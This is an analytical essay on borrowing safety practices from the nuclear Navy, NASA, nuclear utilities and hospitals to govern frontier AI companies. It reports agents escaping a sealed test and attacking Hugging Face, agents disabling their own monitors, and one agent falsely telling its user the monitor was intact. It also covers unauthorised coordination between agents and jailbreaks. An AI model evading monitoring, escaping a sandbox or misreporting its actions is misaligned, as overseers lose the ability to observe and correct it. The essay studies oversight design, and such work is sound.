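On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let the test continue. They may have had good reason to think it was routine, since agents in training try small cheats all the time. A list of conditions for stopping a test, agreed beforehand, would have spared them that judgement. It would also have protected whoever stopped the test, who could have pointed to the list instead of arguing with a colleague about his experiment.

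OpenAI is now drafting triggers of this kind, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Its staff saw both in late May. If the triggers had existed then and had required a stop, the runs would have halted more than six weeks before the attack.

The company could log failed attempts to cheat and stop the run whenever one succeeds, for example when an agent in a sealed test reaches the internet. A rule that stopped a run for every attempt would stop nearly every run, and staff would soon find ways to ignore it. No list of reasons to stop will include a danger nobody has imagined, so individuals also need the right to stop work for reasons not on the list. Kroll and colleagues want organisations to reward their "curmudgeons", the habitually critical people most likely to use such a right.

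### Reports on a legal deadline

Companies can rewrite their own lists, so some proposals would put the duty to report in law. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor August (2026) describes a university chatbot that opened students' personal records it did not need. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no official record because no rule required one. She wants frontier developers to register models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and let independent auditors into their testing environments. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies should log incidents systematically and that independent researchers should ideally investigate the worst ones, including how training produced the behaviour.

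Existing laws mostly don't cover near misses. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, but it defines these largely as events that kill or injure people. August points out that the European Union's reporting duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply until December 2027 and would not cover a near miss that did no harm. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may also not cover the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack.

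Civilian nuclear power has stricter reporting deadlines. If a protection system unexpectedly shuts down a running American reactor, the plant must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within four hours, even if nothing broke, and must normally send a written report within 60 days. If a similar law had required OpenAI to report an escape from a sealed test within 72 hours, a regulator would have known by about the end of May.

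A reporting deadline that starts at discovery doesn't cover incidents that a company fails to notice, so the law would also have to require monitoring. A new regulator also couldn't read every incident report one by one. August writes that OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. The law could set a deadline of hours or days for a short list of events, such as an agent entering someone else's system, and require companies to summarize the rest monthly and keep the raw logs for inspection.

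## What happened when NASA, nuclear utilities and hospitals copied the model

Civilian organisations were copying the nuclear Navy decades before anyone recommended that AI companies do so. NASA, the American power companies and several hospital groups each adopted only some of its practices.

### NASA visits the Navy

In August 2002 NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, a former Navy secretary, arranged for a team to study how the Navy keeps submarines safe. The team watched SUBSAFE audits, toured shipyards and heard from Admiral Bowman. That December its first report, NASA (2002), recommended an independent office to check that projects followed the safety rules, but said a central technical authority like the Navy's "may not be practical" for NASA.

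Six weeks later the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven astronauts. By July 2003 the team had become more ambitious, and in its second report, NASA (2003), it suggested building up the chief engineer's office until that office could act as a technical authority for every programme.

The Navy and NASA treated requirements very differently. The Navy wrote as few as it could, made sure shipyards could meet them, and almost never granted exceptions. NASA often set requirements that it knew a project could not meet, and the programme manager signed a waiver for each shortfall. NASA's approach can work if somebody examines every waiver carefully, but people who see requirements routinely waived may stop treating them as binding.

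They also differed over who could veto a decision. The shuttle's programme manager decided technical questions as well as cost and schedule. The directors of engineering, safety and flight crews sat on his board and could appeal to their own superiors, but none had a veto. The team outlined an alternative in which the project manager, a technical authority and a safety authority would all have to agree. It warned that each extra veto would make the project manager less accountable and move responsibility for safety up to whoever supervised all three.

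Naval Reactors kept technical authority inside the programme, so it was organised more like the shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE. This is evidence against the idea that separate offices explain the Navy's safety record. Its people and machines may explain why its record was better than the shuttle's. Its managers were nuclear engineers, and any of them could put a dissent in front of the director. Its reactors had large safety margins and gave crews a long time to respond, whereas a fault on the shuttle could destroy it quickly. Naval Reactors had also accumulated 5,400 reactor-years of experience.

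The exchange produced little about software, the subject an AI company would most want to learn about. The first report recommended that NASA look at the Navy's contracts, in which the main contractor turns the ship's specification into detailed software specifications and passes still more detailed ones to its suppliers. Each company also stations a group at the company below it to watch the work. In the second report, the team put software off to later meetings with Naval Reactors, where it planned to ask, among other things, how the Navy used mechanical overrides and backups.

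### What NASA kept

The board that investigated the Columbia accident, led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, reported in August 2003. It used SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models and told NASA to create an independent technical authority. The authority would control the technical requirements, decide every waiver request and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Headquarters would fund it directly so that no project could cut its budget.

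NASA took about a year and a half to set the authority up. In early 2005 the chief engineer began issuing warrants to individual specialists, much as the Navy does. O'Keefe left soon afterwards, and his successor, Michael Griffin, reorganised the scheme. By 2007 NASA had given the authority to engineering, safety and medical officials based largely at its field centres. NASA gave up the single central office but kept the more important part, independence from the people with a launch date to meet. The officials still did not answer to project managers for their technical judgements, and the projects did not control their funding.

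That independence had limits. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break off its fuel tank. Griffin, the head of the agency, overruled them, arguing that foam damage would endanger the shuttle but not the crew, who could shelter on the space station until another shuttle fetched them. Scolese and O'Connor accepted that and did not appeal, and Discovery flew safely. The episode still showed real progress. Before Columbia, managers had treated foam as a routine maintenance problem, but now two senior officials had formally objected and Griffin had to give his reasons for launching.

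The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a 68 per cent chance of completing the next 22 safely. Any improvement could also have come from NASA's redesign of the tank and its new inspections of each shuttle in orbit.

### Utilities that inspect each other

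In September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve that stuck open in that accident stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The Davis-Besse operators also cut back the emergency water, but their reactor was running at low power and they found the open valve in time. Nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island. The Navy would have asked which other reactors had that valve, but the power companies had no office responsible for doing this.

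Nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his book about it *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the companies believed that one more bad accident at any plant could put them all out of business. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired admiral who had been the first captain of Nautilus, the first nuclear submarine, and he hired many other Navy veterans. Rees writes that many utility executives had been running their reactors much as they ran coal plants, which a company can safely run until something breaks.

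An INPO inspection team includes engineers borrowed from other power companies. It spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watches people work and compares what they do with standards that go beyond the law. INPO then grades the plant and gives the result to its owner but not to the public. In Rees's account, INPO's president also read out the grades at a private annual meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company heard his grade in front of his peers. The companies' mutual insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums.

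The main thing the nuclear utilities could not copy was the authority to give orders. The director of Naval Reactors can keep a reactor shut down, but the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can only press the owner to act. It spent years criticising the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO, by then about eight years old, had needed the government to act first.

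INPO now has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry. Jeff Place, an INPO executive who started out as an enlisted machinist's mate on nuclear submarines, described its work to Gallier (2026) in the interview *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*. The power companies pay for INPO, and their chief executives make up its board. This resembles the conflict of interest that spoiled the environmental audits in Gujarat, except that a plant owner cannot hire a different INPO. INPO also runs accreditation for the companies' training programmes, under the regulator's supervision. A five-member panel decides whether to renew each accreditation, and three of its members must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

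### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors ran better after 1979. A typical plant shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but only about once a year by the early 1990s. The reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

Several other things changed over the same period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed many new rules after Three Mile Island, including some on training and control rooms. Operators gained experience, and owners closed some poor plants. From the late 1990s many states let power companies compete, and large firms bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that the sales and competition raised the affected reactors' output by about 10 per cent, mainly because the plants spent less time shut down.

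Unplanned shutdowns fell mostly in the 1980s, so competition cannot have caused that improvement, though it may explain part of the later rise in output. INPO and the new federal rules arrived together, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Such a model depends on assumptions about how the plants would have performed without INPO.

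Reliable operation is also an imperfect measure of safety. In the 1980s Japanese reactors shut down unexpectedly far less often than American ones, but Japan had the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators. INPO's inspectors visited Davis-Besse regularly while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

Serious accidents are too rare to show how much INPO improved safety. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when the core melted at Three Mile Island, and they have since run for more than 4,000 without another meltdown. At the earlier rate, there would have been about eight. But a rate based on one accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and this one is inflated because the count stops just after the accident. The record is consistent with INPO having helped a great deal, but also with the regulator being responsible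 for most of the improvement.

### The start-ups that have not joined

INPO, which now has 22 members, says every company licensed to build or run an American nuclear power plant has kept up its membership. The new reactor companies are the first real test of whether a different kind of firm will join too. Many have founders from Silicon Valley, designs to keep secret and investors waiting for a return, so they resemble AI companies more than the old utilities do.

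In April 2026 Camacho asked the nine companies in the Energy Department's pilot programme for advanced reactors about INPO. Only Natura Resources was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join as early as 2026. Three others said joining was possible, two replied without answering, and two did not reply. Camacho describes several of the start-ups as balking, but none told him it had refused.

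Their hesitation has innocent explanations. Most have never run a reactor, and INPO grew up around large conventional plants. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the company knew how the government would oversee very small reactors. INPO had also signed confidentiality agreements with seven companies outside its supplier programme. Scott Morris, a consultant and former Nuclear Regulatory Commission official, was less charitable. He said businesses question anything that does not contribute directly to profit, and newcomers have not yet seen how INPO could save them money. Place told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, but that matters little to a company without a reactor.

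The government is meanwhile relying more on the industry. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has justified plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He also told Camacho that INPO's checks were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". This is a reasonable argument for inspecting INPO's members less, but applying it to other plants would be dangerous. INPO might also lose some influence over its members if they came to doubt that the regulator would act.

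### Hospitals that count their own mistakes

Many hospitals began copying high-reliability organisations in the 2000s, with help from consultants who had worked in nuclear power. They mostly adopted habits such as short daily safety meetings, error reporting and training in speaking up. They generally did not adopt the role of an independent engineer who can refuse a waiver.

In one of the most striking results, Genesis Health System, a group of five hospitals based in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. Genesis counted an event as serious if staff departed from the normal standard of care and the patient suffered more than minor temporary harm. The 2018 paper's lead author, Douglas Cropper, was the group's chief executive.

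An event entered the figures only if somebody reported it, a risk specialist thought it worth investigating, and the investigation found that the care was below standard. Genesis trained its other staff to file reports but had no formal training for doctors, who mostly told a nurse instead. The rate could fall because patients were safer, because staff reported less, or because investigators became more lenient. If 20 patients are harmed every year, and investigators blame substandard care in ten cases one year and five a few years later, the rate halves although just as many patients are hurt.

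A count of zero is also weaker evidence than it seems when events are rare. A hospital that averages one serious event a year will have none in about 37 per cent of years by chance alone.

A before-and-after study without a comparison group can make a safety programme look more effective than it was. In England, the rate of infections from the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins fell by more than half during a programme to prevent them, but it fell just as fast in intensive care units that had not yet started the programme. The Safer Patients Initiative tried to improve safety across whole British hospitals. Hospitals in the scheme improved on many measures, but so did comparable hospitals outside it.

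The strongest evidence in favour comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national network of hospitals. It trained surgical teams in methods borrowed from aviation, such as holding a briefing before an operation and letting anyone challenge the surgeon. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that surgical deaths fell by 18 per cent in a year at 74 hospitals that had done the training, and by 7 per cent at 34 that had not. Deaths are a useful measure because nobody can reclassify them as minor events. However, the trained hospitals started with a slightly higher death rate, so some of their extra improvement may have been a return to normal.

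In 2019 the department began a much broader high-reliability programme at 18 hospitals and then extended it to the rest. At a Missouri hospital that had tried the approach first, staff gave better answers in safety surveys and reported more minor incidents. The researchers counted the extra reports as a success, whereas Genesis judged success by a fall in serious events. Both could be right, because a hospital with good safety practices might report more minor incidents and have fewer serious events. But the number of reports alone is not enough to tell whether patients are safer.

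In 2019 the department's own reviewers searched the literature and found several hospital groups that reported fewer serious events after adopting high-reliability programmes, but hardly any studies with a comparison group. The surgical training therefore has better support than the wider programmes. It was also a narrower change, setting out what a particular team should do before a particular operation.

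AI companies should expect the same problem with their own incident counts. Planted test requests would measure their reviewers better, because nobody can improve the results by reporting fewer incidents.

### An INPO for AI

Several writers have suggested that AI companies build something like INPO. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from voluntary safety schemes in aviation and nuclear power. It concludes that such schemes can play an important part in governing AI, and addresses its recommendations to national regulators as well as industry groups. One of those groups is the Frontier Model Forum, which four leading developers founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. The forum could become a body like INPO if its members let it inspect and grade them.

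In October 2026, Bhardwaj borrowed Rees's phrase in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calling the AI companies hostages of one another. He uses it for two pressures. The first, which created INPO, is that a disaster at one company discredits all of them. The second is a race, in which a company that pushes ahead recklessly makes its rivals feel they have to follow. The race gives companies a reason to skip the mutual inspections that the first pressure encourages. The utilities of 1979 felt little pressure to race, because most of them sold electricity at regulated prices in areas where they had no competitors.

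| What helped INPO | Power companies after 1979 | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An accident at one company hurts the rest | Strongly | To some extent |
| Members can share what they learn | Easily, since few of them competed | With difficulty, since they want the same customers |
| A regulator can shut a member down | Yes | No American law sets up a licensing body for AI |
| Someone can reward good grades | A shared insurer | Nobody yet |
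| Members agree on what to measure | Mostly | Not yet |
| Experienced inspectors are available | Many had left the nuclear Navy | Few, and the companies employ most of them |

The shared danger is real but weaker than it was for reactors. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warned that a single large disaster, a possible "Chernobyl moment" for AI, could destroy public trust and stall the whole field. Politicians do make demands of every company after one fails, as the White House did after the attack on Hugging Face. But the accident at Three Mile Island also wrecked its owner's reactor, while OpenAI's agents did their damage to someone else's computers. A company has less reason to pay for prevention when its accidents mainly harm outsiders.

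Competition is the more serious obstacle. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that it pushes AI companies to put new capabilities ahead of thorough safety work. Competition also gives them secrets to protect, as it does the reactor start-ups. But competitors can still cooperate on safety. INPO kept its members when many of them began competing in the late 1990s, and American airlines pool safety data while competing for passengers. A body like INPO is probably easier to keep going under competition than to start.

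An AI version would also need a way to inspect companies without giving their secrets to rivals. INPO borrows engineers from one member to inspect another, but few AI companies would let a competitor's researcher read their training code. The inspectors could instead be permanent staff, with a cooling-off period before they may join a developer. INPO has about 16 people per member, including borrowed engineers, so an AI version would need roughly 100 people to cover the six companies that signed the White House accord.

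Peach Bottom suggests that such a body would need government backing. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, lists existing US measures, including safety laws in California, New York and Illinois and government tests of models before release. An industry body could build on these, but none would frighten a company as much as the order that closed Peach Bottom. The accord is weaker still. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, objects that it has no effective enforcement.

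Something would also have to replace the insurer. Government agencies and large customers could refuse to buy from a developer with a poor grade, or cloud companies could refuse to rent it computers. The grades could stay private, as INPO's do, so that engineers would speak frankly to inspectors. But the public has less reason to trust AI companies than to trust a supervised power plant, so a regulator should at least see the grades and the worst findings.

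The hardest part of copying the model may be doing it fast enough. NASA needed a year and a half to create its technical authority, INPO had existed for about eight years when it forced change at Peach Bottom, and Genesis reported on nine years of work. AI developers release major models a few months apart. They could adopt some changes quickly, such as having the board give a safety official a veto at its next meeting. But training inspectors, agreeing on measurements and persuading engineers to report their own mistakes would take years, during which developers would release several generations of models.

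## Differences between reactors and AI models that limit the transfer

Even an AI company willing to spend those years would be applying the Navy's practices to AI models, which are very different from reactors. The differences undermine some of the practices, don't affect others, and make a few of them more important.

### Specifying what the machine should do

A sailor can follow a pump procedure because engineers worked out beforehand what the pump should do. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can do this for advanced AI. From 2015 to 2021 he was a physicist at an engineering firm, where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles and a sensor package for a solar probe. He worked on early designs and doesn't claim to be an expert on the later stages.

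In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) describes what his colleagues needed to know before they trusted a device. He then imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches the most capable people, doing what Jeff Bezos did with Amazon.

| What engineers need to know | A sensor on a spacecraft | An AI that founds and runs a company |
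|---|---|---|
| What it should do | Report one measurement at fixed intervals, within set limits for noise and drift | Invent businesses that nobody has thought of |
| Where it will work | In known ranges of temperature, vibration and radiation | In a world that may have changed radically |
| Why it works | A model predicts its performance from the tolerances of its parts | Nobody has a model that predicts its decisions |

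When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written him a specification for a cloud computing business, because that kind of business hadn't been invented. An AI that could invent one would be valuable because it could work without a specification.

Testing depends on the same knowledge. Byrnes's colleagues shook, heated and irradiated a device, then compared the measurements with the predictions of their model of the device. Even if the device still worked, a mismatch could reveal something they had overlooked. Without such a model, a passed test shows only that the system worked that time.

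Byrnes still thinks AI developers need this engineering. The probe's sensor had to work the first time it reached the sun, and he thinks an AGI with a chance to seize power would have to behave well the first time too. He considers the engineers' methods a bare minimum for that and criticizes the AI companies for racing ahead without them. Leveson and her colleagues made a similar complaint about the space shuttle, which its engineers did not fully understand either.

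He was answering Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2021 that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was "one of the dumbest mistakes" smart people had ever made. In 2022 Achiam called for hundreds of pages of specifications that would set the required behaviour and acceptable error for each use of a model. Achiam later led a team devoted to OpenAI's mission. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company disbanded it in early 2026 and made him its chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that he had left by August.

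OpenAI has nevertheless written something like the document he wanted. Its Model Spec, first published in 2024, contains rules that users cannot override, defaults that they can, and worked examples of hard cases. But a shipyard has its drawings before it cuts any steel, while OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it usually aims to keep the text zero to three months ahead of how its models behave now. OpenAI also concedes that training can't cover every situation, and that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then act differently in new situations.

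Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, used 596 short conversations to test how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent. The remaining 13 per cent is not an accident rate, because each conversation counts equally, however dangerous the request. One, for example, checks whether a bot that must answer with a single haiku will refuse to write three. However, the conversations were simple and everyday, nobody tried to trick the model, and none tested agents at work.

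The specifications themselves are part of the problem. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values. The results revealed principles that contradict each other and passages too vague to distinguish a good answer from a bad one. The models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often when they disagreed strongly. This is somewhat encouraging for Achiam's side, because a developer can use such disagreements to find the clauses that need rewriting, much as the Navy kept revising its SUBSAFE criteria.

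### Narrower tasks and forbidden outcomes

Some people who replied to Byrnes thought he had asked for too much, and one suggested aiming for 99.99 per cent success on much narrower tasks. That success rate is fairly easy to check in software. If a model completes about 30,000 independent trials without failing, its developer can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. A model that only just met that standard would still fail about 100 times a day if it made a million attempts daily.

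The 30,000 trials measure reliability only under conditions like those of the test. Byrnes compared relying on such results in other conditions to certifying a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast through cold rain. Users have repeatedly found unusual prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so a good score in ordinary use may reveal little about how the model behaves in hostile use.

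Another reply drew on Leveson's methods and proposed specifying only the outcomes to avoid. For example, an engineer who wants to keep a device from being struck by lightning can forbid the state "outside during a thunderstorm" without describing everything else the device does. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that designers who define a hazard as a state the system must never enter can often design it out, and can include the people and institutions around the software in the analysis.

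Byrnes answers that a capable AI that obeyed a list of prohibitions only to the letter would look for loopholes in it. An AI that reliably obeyed the spirit of the list would need only one line, telling it not to do bad things, but nobody knows how to build such an AI.

His answer works against rules the model has to interpret, but much less well against physical or technical barriers. Engineers can specify that no program in a sandbox may reach the internet, and test this without knowing the model's motives. A further reply made the same point about a switch that cuts power to a data centre. But an AI running a company would need the internet, customers and money, so the barriers that are easiest to specify rule out the most profitable uses.

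The lack of a specification therefore most weakens procedural compliance and certification when a company applies them to the model's behaviour. It weakens them only slightly when they apply to a sandbox, an alarm or an access system, and it barely affects two-person control of the weights. Separation of duties still gives someone the power to refuse, but an inspector with no requirement to check against has to rely on judgement.

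### How quickly mistakes show

Carrier crews land aircraft over and over, and a bad landing is obvious within seconds. Reactor operators also repeat a limited set of operations, and their gauges usually respond soon after a mistake. AI researchers, by contrast, try something new most weeks, and a mistake in training may stay hidden until the model encounters a situation the tests did not cover.

Casualty drills and memorised first actions are much less useful when nobody knows what the next emergency will look like. Researchers also learn less from experience, because one who skipped a precaution last month has probably seen no bad result.

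A safety rule that doesn't fit the work can produce the normalisation of deviance it was meant to prevent. If a company required a signed, step-by-step procedure for every experiment, researchers who couldn't predict the steps would probably write and sign the procedure afterwards. Most of these false records would do no harm, and people who had learned to sign one form without reading it might treat the form for copying model weights the same way.

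This difference affects the aircraft carrier's methods more than SUBSAFE's. A weak weld can go years without leaking, so the Navy already relies on evidence collected at the time of the work. Weapon custodians also get little feedback, since a missing guard makes no difference on most nights.

Chip design may be a closer parallel to AI research than reactor operation. Every chip design is new, and a company can't easily repair a fault in a chip after selling it. In 1994 a division error in Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company $475 million. Chip companies now commonly employ about as many engineers to check designs as to create them. The engineers who check designs search for faults that nobody has described yet, so they rely less on fixed procedures than reactor operators do.

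Sea trials are another way to deal with unknowns. They work because the strain on a hull increases fairly smoothly with depth, so measurements at one depth help predict the strain a little further down. Byrnes doubts that AI will be so predictable. He points out that if physicists feared a large bomb might ignite the atmosphere, they would learn little by first exploding one a tenth the size.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against his view, because OpenAI's staff saw smaller escapes weeks beforehand, so there were warning signs for a staged release to detect. Staged release is still a poor defence against behaviour that appears only once an AI has enough power to make it worth attempting.

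### Copies, updates and short service lives

Custodians of nuclear material count and weigh it, so they can notice when a kilogram is missing. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the company can detect the theft only through access and network records. The company also can't be sure of getting the copy back. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights online. Meta could ask websites to remove the weights, but people had already downloaded them.

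A stolen warhead may still have a coded lock, but model weights have no good equivalent. A company can encrypt the weights in storage, but its computers ordinarily have to decrypt them to run the model, and a thief who gets the decrypted version needs only enough chips to run it. Because the company has so little chance of undoing a theft, two-person control and personnel screening are more important for weights than for many nuclear materials.

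Changes to AI models spread easily, whereas a shipyard alters reactors one ship at a time after months of planning, which gives inspectors time to object. Dobbe describes a related problem that Leveson calls the curse of flexibility, in which software has few physical limits, so designers keep adding to it until they reach the limit of what people can understand.

An AI company can introduce a mistake to all its users overnight and undo it within days, while a navy could do neither across its reactors. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was excessively flattering and sometimes encouraged people's worst impulses. Some expert testers had told the company that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its measured results were good and a trial with a small share of users had gone well.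 Three days later the company began restoring the old version.

AI models are also replaced much sooner than reactor designs. The reactor design in the Navy's Nimitz-class carriers entered service in 1975, and the last of those ships could still be sailing in the 2050s. In March 2026, the newest model in Guo and Wolfe's test was GPT-5.4 Thinking. By early October, OpenAI's staff were working with agents based on GPT-6 and GPT-6.1, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

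That pace weakens annual certification and any practice that depends on long experience with one machine. A naval engineer can learn from decades of repair records for the same kind of pump, but an AI engineer's knowledge of how a model tends to fail may be out of date by the next release. Access rules, sandboxes and stop controls are less affected because the company can keep them when it replaces the model.

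AI companies replace their models often enough to keep their building skills fresh, provided they keep the people who have those skills. In *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, Yang notes that the Navy has built at least one small reactor every year since the 1950s, while construction of civilian reactors stagnated. He attributes much of the Navy's success to the organisation Rickover left behind.

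### A machine that can act on its own safeguards

A reactor can break its safety equipment, but not deliberately. In a naval reactor, the nuclear reaction also tends to slow down as the cooling water gets hotter, which helps the crew. An AI agent, by contrast, may treat a safeguard as an obstacle to finishing its task.

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken it. One falsely told its user that it had left the monitor in place. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off.

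OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the agents' behavior. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously or had some tendency to evade monitoring. These explanations would call for different changes to training, but the difference matters less to the person designing the safeguard, because the monitoring stops in either case.

Dobbe writes that anyone controlling a hazardous process needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. A reactor crew has all four. An AI agent that disables its monitor removes people's way of observing it, and those who rely on the monitor may believe that all is well.

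Written instructions are a weaker safeguard for AI agents than for sailors. A sailor can also misread a procedure, but he has spent a year in training and knows that a captain will ask him about it. Reports that an agent writes about its own work are an even weaker safeguard. The tests that developers run before release correspond only roughly to personnel screening, and any fault they miss will be in every copy of the model.

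The rules for nuclear weapons are a better model than those for reactors for dealing with AI agents that might disable or evade their monitoring, because weapons rules assume that an authorised person might do something wrong. A weapons technician cannot change the rule that requires a second technician. Similarly, an agent shouldn't have permission to change its own monitor, and a person who isn't using the agent should have to approve any change to the monitor. ABC News reports that OpenAI is working to make monitoring harder for models to disable and is developing tests of whether models tend to evade it.

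Separation of duties becomes more important when an agent does the work. A second agent would be a poor approver, since similar models tend to make similar mistakes. Some people who replied to Byrnes thought redundancy among AI systems could help, because if 99.9 per cent of them behaved well, they could catch the rest, as honest staff can in a company. That would require the systems to misbehave independently of one another as well as rarely.

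### Customers, competitors and staff

The Navy buys its reactors for its own use, and Congress pays for them, so Naval Reactors can keep a submarine in harbour for another month without losing business to a competitor. An AI company that holds back a model for a month may lose customers to a rival, along with the revenue that would have paid for the next model.

Safety also gets more expensive as it improves. An engineer who had worked on large cloud systems told Byrnes that beyond about 99.9 per cent reliability, each further improvement costs far more than the last. The company also gives up features that are too complicated to prove correct and the ability to change things quickly. A company that makes these sacrifices while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that defences tend to deteriorate when pressure to save money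 dominates.

Competition doesn't always lower safety standards. The US Navy competed with the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and kept its strict reactor rules. The Soviet Navy, by contrast, rushed the submarine K-19 into service without an adequate backup cooling system for its reactor. When the cooling failed in 1961, eight men died of radiation exposure within weeks. But the American programme could move more slowly without losing its budget, while an AI company that does so may lose its investors.

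AI companies also find it harder to keep staff. Rickover worked on the nuclear fleet for decades, and his successors serve eight-year terms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams. Axios reported that Bakalar had been there less than a year. It also reported that OpenAI was rebuilding its leadership before an expected stock market listing, hoping to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses.

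A safety programme can survive high turnover. Aircraft carrier crews also change quickly, but their chief petty officers stay and teach the newcomers. An AI company that loses its senior safety staff loses its closest equivalent to those chiefs.

The freedom to leave can make it easier to object. An AI engineer with other job offers can contradict his boss at less risk than a sailor, who can't resign the morning after objecting to an order. But the engineer may also own shares that lose value if a launch slips, which gives him a reason to stay quiet. And if he does resign, the launch goes ahead on schedule with one fewer person inside the company objecting to it.

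These incentives most weaken separation of duties and the right to stop work, because both require someone to accept a delay. They matter less for an automatic limit on outgoing data, which costs little and delays no releases. Laws that applied to every developer would reduce the disadvantage of being careful but couldn't make experienced people stay.

### What software makes easier

Software also has advantages for accident investigation. Investigators never established what sank Thresher, and they couldn't repeat the dive with better pipe joints to see whether the boat survived. An AI company can keep a record of every command that an agent ran, restart the agent from an earlier point and change one detail. Anthropic did something like this when it reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident.

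Tests are also easier to repeat on AI models. Guo and Wolfe put the same 596 conversations to six models, whereas a naval examiner can't put six generations of sailors through identical situations. Companies can keep using a test after they replace a model, which partly makes up for how briefly each model is in use. OpenAI built new tests from failures it had seen in real use, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely after release.

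Corrections to an AI model spread as easily as mistakes do. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained them to remember better. The Navy has to teach a lesson like that to each new sailor, while an AI company can teach it once and put the result into every copy of the model. The company still has to check that the next model has learned it.

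Software can also enforce a rule every time. A launch program that refuses to start a test until the sandbox passes inspection doesn't get bored, unlike the sailors on USS Hampton. Software can also watch more closely than a naval supervisor, who could hardly follow everything each sailor does for a whole voyage. OpenAI has built a monitor that reads an agent's whole run instead of judging one action at a time. It looks for signs that the agent is getting round a restriction, and it can pause the session and alert the user.

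These advantages are greatest for two-person control of files, line-up checks and near-miss reporting, because computers can do much of the work. They help least with questions of value, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. Replay is also less reliable if the model recognises the rerun as a test.

A company also has to read the records it keeps, as Anthropic failed to do for months with the logs of its cybersecurity tests.
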